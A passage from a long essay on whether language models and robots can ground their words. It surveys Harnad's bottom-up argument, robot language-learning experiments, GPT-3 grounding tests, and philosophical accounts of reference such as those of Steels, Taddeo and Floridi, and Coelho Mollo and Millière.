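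There are also reasons to treat 1,000 words as a minimum for a real learner. The researchers used only the most common meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered collection of content words. This drops the "not" from "what is not water", so "land" would have the same links if it were defined as "a kind of water". The method identifies which words a learner needs before looking up another, but it doesn't test whether the definition is any good. For example, "what is not water" also describes things that aren't land, such as a sandwich. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that a defining set is enough in principle, though not necessarily in practice.

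The words in the smallest sets aren't all easy to learn by handling things, either. More than half of each set came from the kernel's *core*, a block of words that nearly all help to define one another, directly or through other words. The core words in the sets tended to be common and learned early, but they were less concrete than core words picked at random. A robot that had learned the names of 1,000 household objects would know enough words, but probably not a selection that could define the rest.

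PVAE-BERT's 22 content words are about 2% of Harnad's 1,000 and 6% of the Cambridge set. Half of them are synonyms of the other half, so they have only 11 distinct meanings, and very little could be defined with words like "push", "red" and "slowly". By Harnad's standard, the training leaves almost all of BERT's vocabulary as ungrounded as before. However, the instructions used to train a large VLA could well include an entire defining set. Harnad's case against such a system would have to depend on how it learned the words, not how many it learned.

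### Learning by trial and by hearsay

*The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil* (Cangelosi and Harnad, 2001) explored the two ways of learning in a simulation. Small neural networks foraged for 40 mushrooms on a grid of 400 squares. Mushrooms with spotted tops were good to eat. If a mushroom had a dark stalk, the forager had to mark its location. If it had both features, the forager had to eat it, mark its location and later return there, where more would grow. Three other features were irrelevant.

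The population of 100 foragers evolved for 200 generations, with the best 20 in each generation producing five offspring apiece. They evolved the ability to move around and approach mushrooms. Each forager then had to learn to eat and mark during its lifetime, through correction, along with the calls EAT and MARK.

In a second stage of life, the foragers learned when to return. One group learned by "toil", seeing a mushroom's features, trying a response and being corrected. The other learned by "theft", hearing another forager's calls without seeing the features. Among the best foragers, those that learned by theft correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms on average, compared with 44.1 for those that learned by toil. When the researchers started with equal numbers of each and let them compete to reproduce, the thieves made up the whole population in under ten generations.

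Calls are probably easier to learn from because the thieves heard the same call for every mushroom of the same kind, while the toilers had to learn to ignore three irrelevant features.

The simulation shows how valuable hearsay can be to a learner who has some grounded words. It doesn't test whether the grounding had to come first, because both groups began with the same period of toil. Testing that would require a third group that heard the calls from birth and learned to deal with the mushrooms afterwards. Harnad thinks such a group would fail, because he argues that hearsay works only if some of its words already name categories the learner has. This is his argument about the dictionary, which he repeats in *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002).

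The toil was also rather easy. Each network received "spotted top" as a single input of 1 or 0, so it never had to find the spots in an image. After each attempt, the training procedure supplied the correct response, whereas a stomach ache would only indicate that the response was wrong.

### A robot arm that starts without text

A more recent system starts from real camera images. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues trained a network on recordings of a robot arm grasping, moving and stacking coloured blocks. Five colours and eight actions gave 40 combinations, such as "move green left" and "put red on blue". The network had no pretraining on text, and each of the 20 words in its vocabulary was represented only by its position in a list.

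This network has its own binding loss. It represents a sentence by a vector $s$ of ten numbers. At each time step $t$, the part of the network that integrates vision and movement predicts a vector $p_t$, and training penalises the difference between the two:

$$L_{\text{binding}} = k \sum_t (p_t - s)^2$$

Here $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the loss in PVAE-BERT, this loss has no term that pushes mismatched pairs apart. It doesn't need one, because the network also has to reproduce each sentence from its vector, which it couldn't do if every sentence had the same vector.

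Given an instruction, the trained network searches for internal values that fit the sentence, then uses them to generate joint angles and predicted images. The researchers compared these plans with recorded movements but didn't run the plans on the arm, partly because each one took several minutes to compute and the images were too coarse for reliable grasping.

After training on 32 of the 40 combinations, the network had an average error of 0.036 on the eight it had not seen, and 0.031 on familiar combinations with the blocks in new positions. In a smaller version with three colours and three actions, trained on seven of nine combinations, the error on new combinations was 0.066. The larger version had more training data, but covering most of the combinations evidently helped too. When the researchers trained it on only 16 of the 40, its error rose to 0.071, although it still had more than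 twice as many examples as the smaller version.

The network was worse at describing what it saw. It produced the right sentence for 71% of recordings that showed new combinations and 72.5% of those that showed familiar ones. The researchers suspect that noise in the camera images is the cause.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined the sentence vectors and found the stacking sentences on one side, the moving sentences on the other, and the grasping sentences in between, with much the same layout for each colour. They conclude that learning to move shaped the representation of language. Shared words could explain some of this, since every stacking sentence contains "put" and "on", but they don't explain why "grasp" falls in the middle. That position makes more sense if the layout reflects movements, because the arm has to grasp a block before it can move or stack it.

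The experiment shows that a robot can learn to recombine words without a language model. But it only partly follows Harnad's order. The network learned words and movements together from the start, instead of learning categories before their names. It also learned from recordings of a pre-programmed arm, without any trial and error of its own.

In later work from the same laboratory, robots learn actions and language by exploring for themselves (*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, 2025). OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026) reports that robots rewarded for satisfying their curiosity learned tasks such as "push left magenta dumbbell" significantly faster than robots without that reward. Learning by exploration is closer to the learning Harnad describes, although these robots, too, learn language and action at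 the same time.

### Why acting might matter

A learner who acts gets a kind of evidence that one who only watches or reads doesn't. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) compare generative AI with living organisms and describe both as having internal models that make predictions. An organism needs its model to control the exchanges with its surroundings that keep it alive, so it has to predict what its own actions will do, and every action tests the prediction. They argue that this constant testing is essential to developing genuine understanding.

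Evolution and child development support part of Harnad's bottom-up order. Animals had to manage their bodies long before any of them spoke, and children reach for things before they can name them. Human language therefore develops in a creature that already has a well-tested model of its surroundings. A language model learns from what people have written, without doing any of that testing itself.

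But the argument is about acting, and it doesn't follow that acting has to come before words. A robot that began with a language model could also try things, fail and adjust. The argument does count against training only on recordings of a robot that someone else is steering, because the model then gets no feedback from its own mistakes.

### A chatbot that watches videos and handles objects

*Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?* also addresses an objection from an unnamed colleague, who thought Harnad might be "arguing from lack of imagination". The colleague suggested giving a chatbot a robot body and letting it connect the essential words from the dictionary study to things in the world. It could learn how objects behave from video, using something like V-JEPA, a system that builds a model of the world from unlabelled footage, and learn about things like gravity by reaching out and handling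 objects. Everything the chatbot already knew about the relations between words would then be connected to the world.

Harnad first answers that people learn categories by finding out what to do with the things in them, not by associating words with entities. This doesn't weaken the proposal much, because a robot that handles objects and learns from the results could be learning categories the same way. Harnad also allows his own robot to learn features from unlabelled input. In *Language Writ Large*, he says that top-down grounding is impossible "from words alone", but the colleague was proposing to use more than words.

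His second, stronger answer is to ask what the language model would contribute. If the robot has to learn roughly 1,000 categories by seeing and handling things, it learns them from the bottom up, without help from the language model.

Even so, a language model that contributes nothing in the early stages might be useful later. Once the robot could pick out water, land and small things, the model would already contain the information that a pond is a small lake, along with nearly everything else a tutor could tell the robot. Harnad accepts that a model could supply such descriptions from outside, and his colleague proposes that they could become the robot's own.

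Whether training a language model to control a robot could ground its words depends on what the training changes. The skill the robot acquires by handling water has to connect with the representation of "water" that the model uses in its descriptions. If the skill develops in a separate part of the network, the robot may become very good at pouring while that representation stays the same. Harnad's argument allows either result.

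### Whether the order matters if the result is the same

Imagine two robots with identical bodies and networks, down to the last connection. One learned categories first, then names, then descriptions. The other began as a language model and learned to act later. They would do the same thing in every situation, so either both would pass T3 or neither would.

Harnad treats T3 as the best available test, and T3 measures what a system can do, so he can hardly say that only the first robot's words are grounded. In a follow-up post, he dismissed a talking robot's demonstration as a toy, but said that the robot would have grounded T3 capacity if it could do the same sort of thing "with anything it can talk about". He did not require it to have learned in any particular order.

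He also accepts that a creature can have grounded categories without having learned them. Cangelosi and Harnad write that the toil behind a category may be "individual or evolutionary", so an animal born able to recognise a predator has that category even though its ancestors did the work. If inherited categories can be grounded, it's hard to see why a network copied from one robot to another should lose its grounding. T3 doesn't support the view that a symbol's meaning depends partly on its history, which would allow identical networks to differ in meaning.

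The best reply on Harnad's side is that the second robot will never exist. A network that starts from text may form different connections from one that starts with objects, because fine-tuning changes a network only as much as is needed to reduce errors on the training data. A model that already has a workable representation of "cup" from text might learn to reach for cups without ever learning the features that make something a cup. The first robot would have no such representation to rely on. Harnad claims that the language model won't help, and he calls this a "prediction", which fits this reading better than the claim that top-down grounding is impossible by definition.

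The two small robot systems offer some indirect support. In PVAE-BERT, the embeddings of movements came to be arranged like those of the descriptions, while in the Okinawa network, the sentence vectors seem to have come to be arranged like the movements. So the design of the training can affect whether language shapes the representation of movement or the reverse. But both systems learned words and movements together, and they differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of learning one before the other. A direct test would train the same network on the same text and robot experience in both orders, then compare how the two versions handled unfamiliar objects and instructions. If a system that began as a language model went on to pass T3, Harnad's prediction would be wrong, and by his own test the system's words would be grounded.

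## The case that binding grounds the words it covers

Many roboticists judge grounding one word at a time. They call a word grounded if a system can use it to pick out or produce the right thing, whatever else it can't do. PVAE-BERT nearly always described its test movements correctly, so by this standard its training grounded "push" and "red". The order in which the system encountered the word and the thing also doesn't matter on this view.

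### A method for recognising a ball

Steels (2008) states this view most boldly, in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* For Steels, a symbol such as "ball" is associated with a concept, which applies to certain objects. Some symbols also have a *method* for deciding whether the concept applies to an object, such as a classifier that runs on sensor data. Steels calls a symbol grounded if it has an effective method of this kind.

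Plenty of ordinary words have no direct link to perception, and Steels gives "serendipity" and "holy water" as examples. A robot might learn to recognise a bottle of wine, but he thinks recognising a Bordeaux is hopeless for anyone who can't read the label and isn't an expert. People use such words without trouble because they also link words to other words and things to other things.

Steels blames much of the dispute on two uses of the word "symbol". In programming languages such as LISP, a symbol is an address in the computer's memory that leads to a stored name and perhaps a value or a definition. He calls these *c-symbols*. The symbols that philosophers and psychologists discuss, which he calls *m-symbols*, stand for something by convention. A token in a language model looks like a c-symbol, since it is a number that leads to an entry in a table of embeddings, but that doesn't establish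 whether it is also an m-symbol.

If having a method were enough, robots would have had grounded symbols since the early 1970s. Shakey, a robot of that period, could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its designers had worked out and programmed how it would detect something "big" or a "pyramid", and Steels accepts that the meanings therefore came from them. He thinks Harnad is asking for a robot that links its symbols to the world by itself.

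Steels doesn't think supervised learning meets this demand either. In supervised learning, a robot learns its own classifier from examples of when a word is appropriate and when it isn't, but people still arrange the robot's world, choose the examples and supply the words. Steels writes that this route has not solved the problem and that "I believe it never will". His objection seems to apply to PVAE-BERT and most VLAs too, because they learn from descriptions and recordings that people supply. Steels did declare the problem solved, but by a different method from the one engineers now use.

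### Robots that invented their own colour words

Steels based his claim on experiments in which robots made up their own words. In one of them, robots walk up to a table of colour samples and play a guessing game:

1. The speaker chooses a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one.
2. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has no word, it joins random syllables into one, such as "wabado".
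3. The hearer looks up the word, applies its own classifier to the samples and points to one.
4. If the hearer points to the sample the speaker chose, both strengthen their link between the word and the category, and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used.

A population of 20 agents started with no words or colour categories, and came to share a vocabulary and succeed in almost every game. Talking to one another evidently shaped their colour categories as well as the names. The categories became more alike, whereas those of agents that only practised telling colours apart ended up more varied.

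Nobody gave these agents a vocabulary or labelled examples, so Steels concludes that they generated their own meanings. By "solved" he means that researchers now understand enough to build groups of robots that do this, not that the robots have anything close to a human language.

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) objects that the programmers still decided what would count as success. This is a serious problem for Steels, who holds that a feature is meaningful only if it matters to the agent in some task, as the colour of a mushroom matters to someone who wants to eat it. Colour matters to the robots only because someone built them to play a game about colour, and they have no other use for the samples.

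### From names to relations between words

Deb Roy, who built conversational robots at MIT, connected words to more than a classifier. *Semiotic Schemas* (Roy, 2005) describes robots that interpret words using schemas, which are structured beliefs about their surroundings. The robots tie these schemas to the physical world through a cycle of acting, perceiving and predicting. Such a robot could link "cup" to how cups look and also to what it expects to see and feel when it reaches for one.

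In *Grounding words in perception and action* (Roy, 2005), Roy argued that such systems help explain how a word's meaning shifts with context (a heavy book weighs less than a light suitcase), which purely symbolic models can't easily do. When the robot described in *A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning* (Roy, 2007) hears a sentence, the sentence changes the memory that guides the robot's perception and movement. The sentence can therefore affect what the robot does later, even if the robot does nothing at the time.

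These robots had small vocabularies, and the words mostly stood for things in front of them. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi reviewed the progress and found that robots could learn "indexical" representations, in which a word is tied to a thing much as smoke is tied to fire. Cangelosi found that the step most in need of research was getting from these representations to a system in which words also relate to one another.

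Language models, by contrast, learn an enormous number of relations between words but no links from words to the things they stand for. In 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that text alone is too narrow an experience for learning meaning, because words get their meaning from how people use them in the world. Many researchers have since added images and robot recordings to models that have already learned how words relate. The case for doing so depends on whether linking a few words to the world can also ground the rest of the vocabulary.

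### A lost language and a short key

A detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, would be nearly useless by itself. If someone then found a short text in both Linear A and English that was enough to work out the language, the whole encyclopaedia would become readable, even though the short text contained far less information.

A short key is enough because the person who wrote the encyclopaedia knew the world it describes, so the patterns among its words reflect patterns in that world. Suppose you suspect that one word means "fur" and that another means either "rabbit" or "stew". If the two nearly always appear together, "rabbit" is the better guess. A book of random characters would have no such patterns, so its key would have to contain all the information the book was supposed to provide.

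Pretraining on text might give a language model something like the encyclopaedia, and the robot's recordings and their descriptions might act as the key. The robot would need direct experience of the things that only some words refer to. We can call those words anchors. What the model had learned from text would then connect the other words to the world.

If this works, it weakens Harnad's case for building from the bottom up. He wanted the robot to begin by grounding enough words to define all the others. A language model might need fewer grounded words as anchors, because it learns from the whole pattern of a word's use, not just its definition.

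The comparison makes the robot seem better off than it is, though. The English half of the key helps only people who already know English, which is the advantage Harnad noticed in codebreakers. A robot's key has to pair words with images and movements, and the robot can use the pairs only if it can already tell those images and movements apart.

### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to the idea that structure can determine what words are about. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, and Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing except how many things there are.

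The four main compass directions make a convenient example. Suppose a model has learned from text only that "north" is opposite "south" and "east" is opposite "west". It now has to match the four words to the four real directions. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this, and 8 of them keep opposites opposite. We then add anchors:

| What we show the model | Matches that keep opposites opposite |
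|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| "North" | 2 |
| "North" and "south" | 2 |
| "North" and "east" | 1 |

Two well-chosen anchors are enough to fix all four words. Adding "south" to "north" doesn't help, because the model could already infer south from north.

This calculation assumes that the model's word "opposite" already has its usual meaning. Newman argued that a description of pure structure doesn't include that meaning. It specifies only that *some* relation pairs the first word with the second and the third with the fourth. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, all 24 matches are acceptable. For example, we could attach "south" to the real east and "east" to the real south, then let "opposite" stand for whatever relation pairs north with east and south with west. This relation is bizarre, but the structure doesn't rule it out.

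Anchors for "north" and "east" alone still leave two ways to match "south" and "west", and for each there is some relation that could serve as "opposite". The learner can choose between them only if we also tie "opposite" to the world, perhaps through the act of turning round, or if it tends to consider only fairly simple relations.

A robot probably does have such a disposition. Similar arm movements produce similar joint angles, and a network can learn relations based on that similarity much more easily than an arbitrary list of pairs. The anchors can therefore help it learn other words. But this disposition is a fact about the robot and its training, and we can't establish it by studying the text. Harnad would presumably add that the robot must be able to detect opposites before "the opposite of north" can teach it anything, just as it must be able to recognise stripes before it can learn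 what a zebra is.

### Teaching GPT-3 where north is

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether giving text-only models anchors for some words would help them with others. They represented a direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so that a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". They represented a colour as its RGB code, three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue.

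The researchers put correctly labelled examples in the model's prompt, then gave it a new grid or colour code to label, without retraining it. In the hardest test, the answer was a word that hadn't appeared among the labels. For example, the prompt might include grids labelled "north", "east" and "northeast", when the correct label for the new grid was "south". For colours, each prompt contained 63 labelled examples from a set of 367. Six were the primary and secondary colours, and the rest came from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. The model then had to name colours outside that region.

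A model could have memorised tables of RGB codes from the web. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the tests in "rotated" worlds, where they turned all the directions or colours together, so that "north" might label what is really east. The relations between the words stayed the same, but memorised facts would now give the wrong answer. Someone lost in the woods who mistakes east for north will also mistake west for south, and a model that used the relations should do the same. In "random" worlds, the researchers shuffled the labels, which destroyed the relations too.

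These are the scores of GPT-3, the largest model they tested, on words absent from the examples:

| Domain | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top, bottom) | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Eight compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Rotation hardly affected GPT-3, while shuffling cut its scores by half or more. When the researchers accepted any of the model's three most probable answers, it got 60% of the compass directions right in the original worlds and 9% in the random ones. The four smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, never got above 14% when only their most probable answer counted.

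The random worlds bear directly on Newman's objection. In each one, some peculiar relation would make the shuffled labels fit the structure perfectly. GPT-3 did badly in these worlds and better when the labels followed the ordinary geometry of a grid or a colour space, so the mere existence of a fitting relation wasn't enough for it to do well.

Still, GPT-3 was wrong about 70% of the time or more, even in the original worlds. The scoring was also lenient. Part of a colour's name earned full credit, so "blue" would count for "navy blue", and "blue" was always among the examples. GPT-3 may therefore have earned some of its colour score by copying the label of the nearest example, which requires no knowledge of how colour words relate. Patel and Pavlick found lower scores but the same trends when they required an exact match, so copying can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3's wrong answers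 also tended to be closer to the right colour than random colour names. In one case it answered "wine" for dark red.

A bigger limitation is that the "world" in these tests was text. GPT-3's training text included a great deal about numbers and grids, so the anchors linked some of its words to other words. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that digits can't capture the detail of a real image. Their results show that a model can use a few examples to line up one structure with another, but not that it can do this with camera images.

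Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared the embeddings of language models from four families, the newest being LLaMA-2, with vision models' embeddings of real images. If text and images lead to the same structure, words should be arranged in the language models' embeddings roughly as the corresponding pictures are in the vision models'. The match was partial and varied with how common a word was and how many meanings it had. Larger language models matched the vision models better than smaller ones in the same family did.

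Patel and Pavlick taught and tested words from the same domain. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) instead examines links between different kinds of words, such as whether learning "sphere" can help to ground "round". Its object embeddings come from how the objects move when a simulated agent tries to stack them. An affine map connects these to word embeddings. Such a map can stretch, turn and shift a whole space but can't rearrange it point by point, so it can work well only if the two spaces already have a similar structure.

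All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Current models would very likely do much better on the grids, but that would be weaker evidence for the argument about text, because the leading models also train on images and their training data may now include descriptions of the test.

The argument also needs evidence from robots. In PVAE-BERT, the embeddings of movements were arranged like those of their descriptions, but the binding loss had pushed the two sets together, so we can't tell whether their arrangements would have matched without it. A better test would be to leave some words out of the robot's training and see whether it could act on them.

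### Meaning supplied from outside

Suppose the anchors work and a robot obeys instructions containing words that nobody paired with a movement. Some philosophers would still say that its words aren't grounded, because people supplied all the meaning. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned this complaint into a formal requirement. (This is the same Luciano Floridi who later wrote that language models circumvent the problem.) Their *zero semantical commitment condition* has three parts:

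- The system may not start with any built-in meanings.
- Nobody who already understands a language may supply it with meanings from outside.
- It may have other resources of its own, such as sensors, motors and learning algorithms.

Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and found that all of them broke the condition. Harnad's networks learn categories from feedback about the correct names, so someone has to know the names already. Taddeo and Floridi call this grounding "entirely extrinsic". They think networks that learn without labels also break the condition, because designers build in biases and then check whether the networks' categories make sense.

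One of Taddeo and Floridi's examples is Kismet, a robotic head at MIT. A trainer shows Kismet a green object while saying "green", then hides the object and brings it back only if Kismet looks for it and makes a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi argue that the trainer provides the link between word and object, and that this is little different from uploading a table of words and their meanings. They also think Kismet learns "green" as the name of that one object, as a black dog might be called Blackie, and wouldn't apply it to other green things.

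PVAE-BERT breaks the condition because its designers decided that a movement would be described by a verb, a colour and a speed, and they wrote every description. A typical VLA breaks it on a much larger scale. It learns first from a vast amount of text by people who already knew what their words meant, and then from instructions that people wrote for the robot. The anchoring argument makes the problem worse because it relies on human writers having put the structure of the world into the text.

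### Children don't invent their words either

One reply is that children learn the word "green" from people who already know it, often while someone points at a green thing. If help from competent speakers prevented grounding, children's words wouldn't be grounded.

Taddeo and Floridi anticipate this. They say we can take for granted that a child has an innate disposition to learn language and a community that already speaks one. With a machine, the question is how it could come to have meanings at all, and assuming it has a child's abilities would beg that question.

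This answer is partly convincing, but it changes the objection. If a child can get words from others because the child already has the right abilities, then getting words from others is not a problem, and the question is whether the robot has those abilities too. The condition is also stricter than anything we ask of people, since Taddeo and Floridi allow the child an innate disposition and a community of teachers. Müller thinks this is a mistake, because the realistic question is how a species could develop meaning over many generations, and a ban on anything innate seems to rule out the answer.

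Part of the disagreement is about what "intrinsic" means. Harnad contrasted a system's own meanings with those of the symbols in a book, which mean nothing without a reader. A robot trained on human descriptions isn't much like a book in this respect, because it would still reach for the cup when told "pick up the cup" even if all its engineers disappeared. People supplied the link between its words and actions, but the robot no longer needs them to interpret it. Taddeo and Floridi are concerned with where the link came from, while the roboticists' standard concerns what the system can do with it now. The second reading seems closer to Harnad's view, since he doesn't object to taking a name from other people.

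The reply about children may also not extend to robots. *Social Language Learning* contrasts two accounts of how children learn words. In one, the child passively receives many examples of speech paired with situations, with little feedback from the speaker. In the other, the child learns through social exchange. Training a VLA on recordings resembles the passive account. If children need the exchange, their learning words from others doesn't support the case for a robot that never had it.

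### A solution without goals

Taddeo and Floridi later proposed a way to meet their own condition in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). They take a symbol's first meaning to be the internal state that an action produces in the robot. Their imaginary robot has two parts. One moves around a laboratory, and each kind of action, such as turning left, puts it into a particular state. The other monitors these states and attaches symbols to them. No trainer tells the robot which symbol to use. The robot's goal doesn't affect the meaning either, so the symbol stands for the state that turning left produces, whether the robot was avoiding a wall or moving at random.

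Taddeo and Floridi leave out goals because a designer would have to supply them. Müller argues that without goals, the robot isn't trying to do anything, and no use of a symbol can be better than another. The robot is then like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which Taddeo and Floridi don't credit with meaning. If the robot does have goals, they must be innate or come from outside, and Müller thinks either would break the condition.

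The lack of goals also makes it hard to see how the robot could misuse a symbol. If it turns left by mistake, the symbol names the state that results, and a word that can't be applied wrongly doesn't seem to have a meaning. PVAE-BERT does better here, since "slide blue slowly" is a mistake when the cube is red. But the researchers supplied the standard that makes it a mistake, which the condition forbids.

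Müller concludes that nobody can meet the condition. He recommends working on the easier problem of explaining what meaning enables people to do and reproducing it in machines. He separates this from the "hard" problem of how anything physical gives rise to meaning, which he thinks involves conscious experience. If he is right about the easier problem, engineers can supply as many descriptions as they like. They still have to test the robot in changed scenes to show that it has learned to pick out cups and not, say, whatever stood on the left during training.

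## The case that words can refer without a body

Harnad and the roboticists disagree about how much of a language a robot has to ground, but they all think sensing and acting link words to things. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a system's words could be about the world even if the system had never sensed or moved anything. If they are right, a robot arm might add to what a language model's words mean, but it wouldn't determine whether those words mean anything.

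### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Text contains only the expressions, which they call form, so they conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.

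In an example from Bender and Koller, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders, although it has never come across most of the things they write about. Bender and Koller think a request for help building a coconut catapult would expose the octopus. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such requests plausibly, so they suppose instead that the islanders never notice the switch. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

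Ramidi and Scharp (2026) propose in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that systems trained separately on text, images, sound or brain recordings arrange what they represent in much the same way. If so, an octopus with a camera could learn what the islanders' words refer to. It could build embeddings of its pictures and search for a transformation that lines them up with embeddings of the words. Once it had identified some of the words, it could use the same transformation to work out others, and perhaps produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one.

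Some of the evidence they review is stronger than the partial match that Li and colleagues found. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten classes of image to ten words without paired examples. A computer can check all 3,628,800 possible matchings, and the best one was up to 100% correct. A method that could also handle larger problems labelled 51.1% of images correctly on a standard ten-class test, where guessing would get 10%. Aho and colleagues gave a model some known word-image links and asked it to match two new words to two new images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known links and 90% with 83.

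These results suggest that Newman's objection is less damaging in practice than the compass example makes it look. Compass directions are unusually symmetrical, so several matchings fit equally well. Everyday things are less symmetrical. A cat resembles a dog much more than it resembles a truck, for example, and a matching that ignored this would fit badly.

But the octopus needed a camera, so its escape doesn't show that text alone is enough. Matching words with pictures also doesn't explain what makes the pictures about coconuts. Ramidi and Scharp answer that people write about and photograph certain things together because they experience them together. They suggest that a model's words are grounded if they co-occur in the right patterns and those patterns were caused in the right way. They don't claim that the shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality, since "dragon"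 has a place in it too. They also acknowledge that the methods for making embeddings may create some of the similarity.

### Meaning as a role, and thought without senses

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts rather than from a direct link to things. "Bachelor", for instance, is tied to "unmarried" and "wedding". This role depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, so we can't rule out meaning in a language model just because it learned from text. On this view, a robot body would matter only if it changed those relations.

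Explaining a word's meaning by its relations to other concepts works well for words such as "unicorn", which have a meaning but nothing to refer to. It works less well for "cup", because a robot told to fetch a cup needs the word to refer to cups. Many networks of concepts could be equally coherent, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think something outside the network has to determine which one applies to our world.

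In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without any capacity to sense. Such a being is easiest to imagine doing mathematics. If pure thinkers are possible, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. But this doesn't show that any existing model does think, and a pure thinker's grasp of the number seven is little evidence of whether it could think about cups.

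Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that language models face the symbol grounding problem. He traces the problem to the theory that the mind is a symbol system, and he argues that natural language raises the same problem only if we accept certain theories of meaning. He sees no good reason to accept those theories or to suppose that language models run on an inner language of thought.

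This is a fair point about Harnad's original problem, which concerned symbol systems in a strict sense. But it may not eliminate the vector version, because we can ask whether a network's internal states are about anything without assuming that they form a language.

### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most detailed argument that words can refer without a body. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

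- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it is about, as the name "Paris" or a map of Paris is connected to the city.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to sensory or motor representations in the same system. "Football" might be connected to the movement of kicking and the look of a pitch.
- **Relational grounding** connects words to other words, as in "bachelors are unmarried males".
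- **Communicative grounding** is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, looked up rules about blood infections in this way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat reference as basic because the other four connect representations to more representations. If "football" gets its meaning from an inner image, we still need to know what makes that image an image of a football. Harnad's icons resemble the things that cause them, but then the resemblance has to explain the connection to the world, and linking a word to the icon doesn't help. They conclude that Harnad's solution fails by his own standard. (They allow that a word like "and" may need nothing beyond its role in reasoning.)

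This criticism of Harnad is a little harsh. His networks learn from feedback, so they don't rely on resemblance alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account of reference also relies on a history of correction.

### Carrying information, and being kept for it

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account from theories of how brain states can be about things. They set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something.

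The *information condition* requires the state to carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The system must also use the state for that information. This can't be enough, because a representation must be capable of being wrong, and smoke that appears without a fire isn't wrong about anything.

The *selection condition* requires that evolution, learning or training kept the state because the information it carried was useful. This supplies a standard of correctness. Biologists explain the heart's function in a similar way. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist today because pumping kept earlier animals alive, so a heart that thumps without pumping is failing. Cells in the visual cortex likewise have the function of detecting edges. Some drawings make people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there, and the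 cells that respond to those missing edges *misrepresent* the drawing.

On this account, two identical networks can differ in meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers, but none of its states would refer to anything, because no training had selected them. Harnad's T3 couldn't distinguish the two. The account doesn't favour Harnad's bottom-up order, though. Whether a robot learned words or categories first, it would have a history of selection, and that history might be of the right kind.

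### How a model trained on text could qualify

A text-only model meets the information condition indirectly, because people write about the world they live in and patterns in their text carry information about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to someone who knows about enriched uranium only from reading. That person's thoughts are still about uranium, although the information came through other people.

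Harnad would object that the reader already knows something about metals and rocks from experience, whereas the model learns every word in this second-hand way. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this difference is substantial. But they think the question is whether the model's states have meaning of their own, and that this doesn't depend on whether other people helped supply that meaning.

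The selection condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, a prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. The clearest way to make success depend on facts about the world is *preference tuning*. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the ones they prefer. Suppose they choose only for truth. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Sydney" or "Canberra", and training would favour "Canberra". It would therefore strengthen internal states that carry correct information about Australia. If the tuned model later gave a false answer, its states would be failing to do what training had selected them to do.

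The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model's words have meaning, when pretraining is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since simple organisms can have meaningful states and a complex system might have none. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether the models could be just as successful if their words didn't refer. If they could, it is hard to see what evidence would show that their words do refer.

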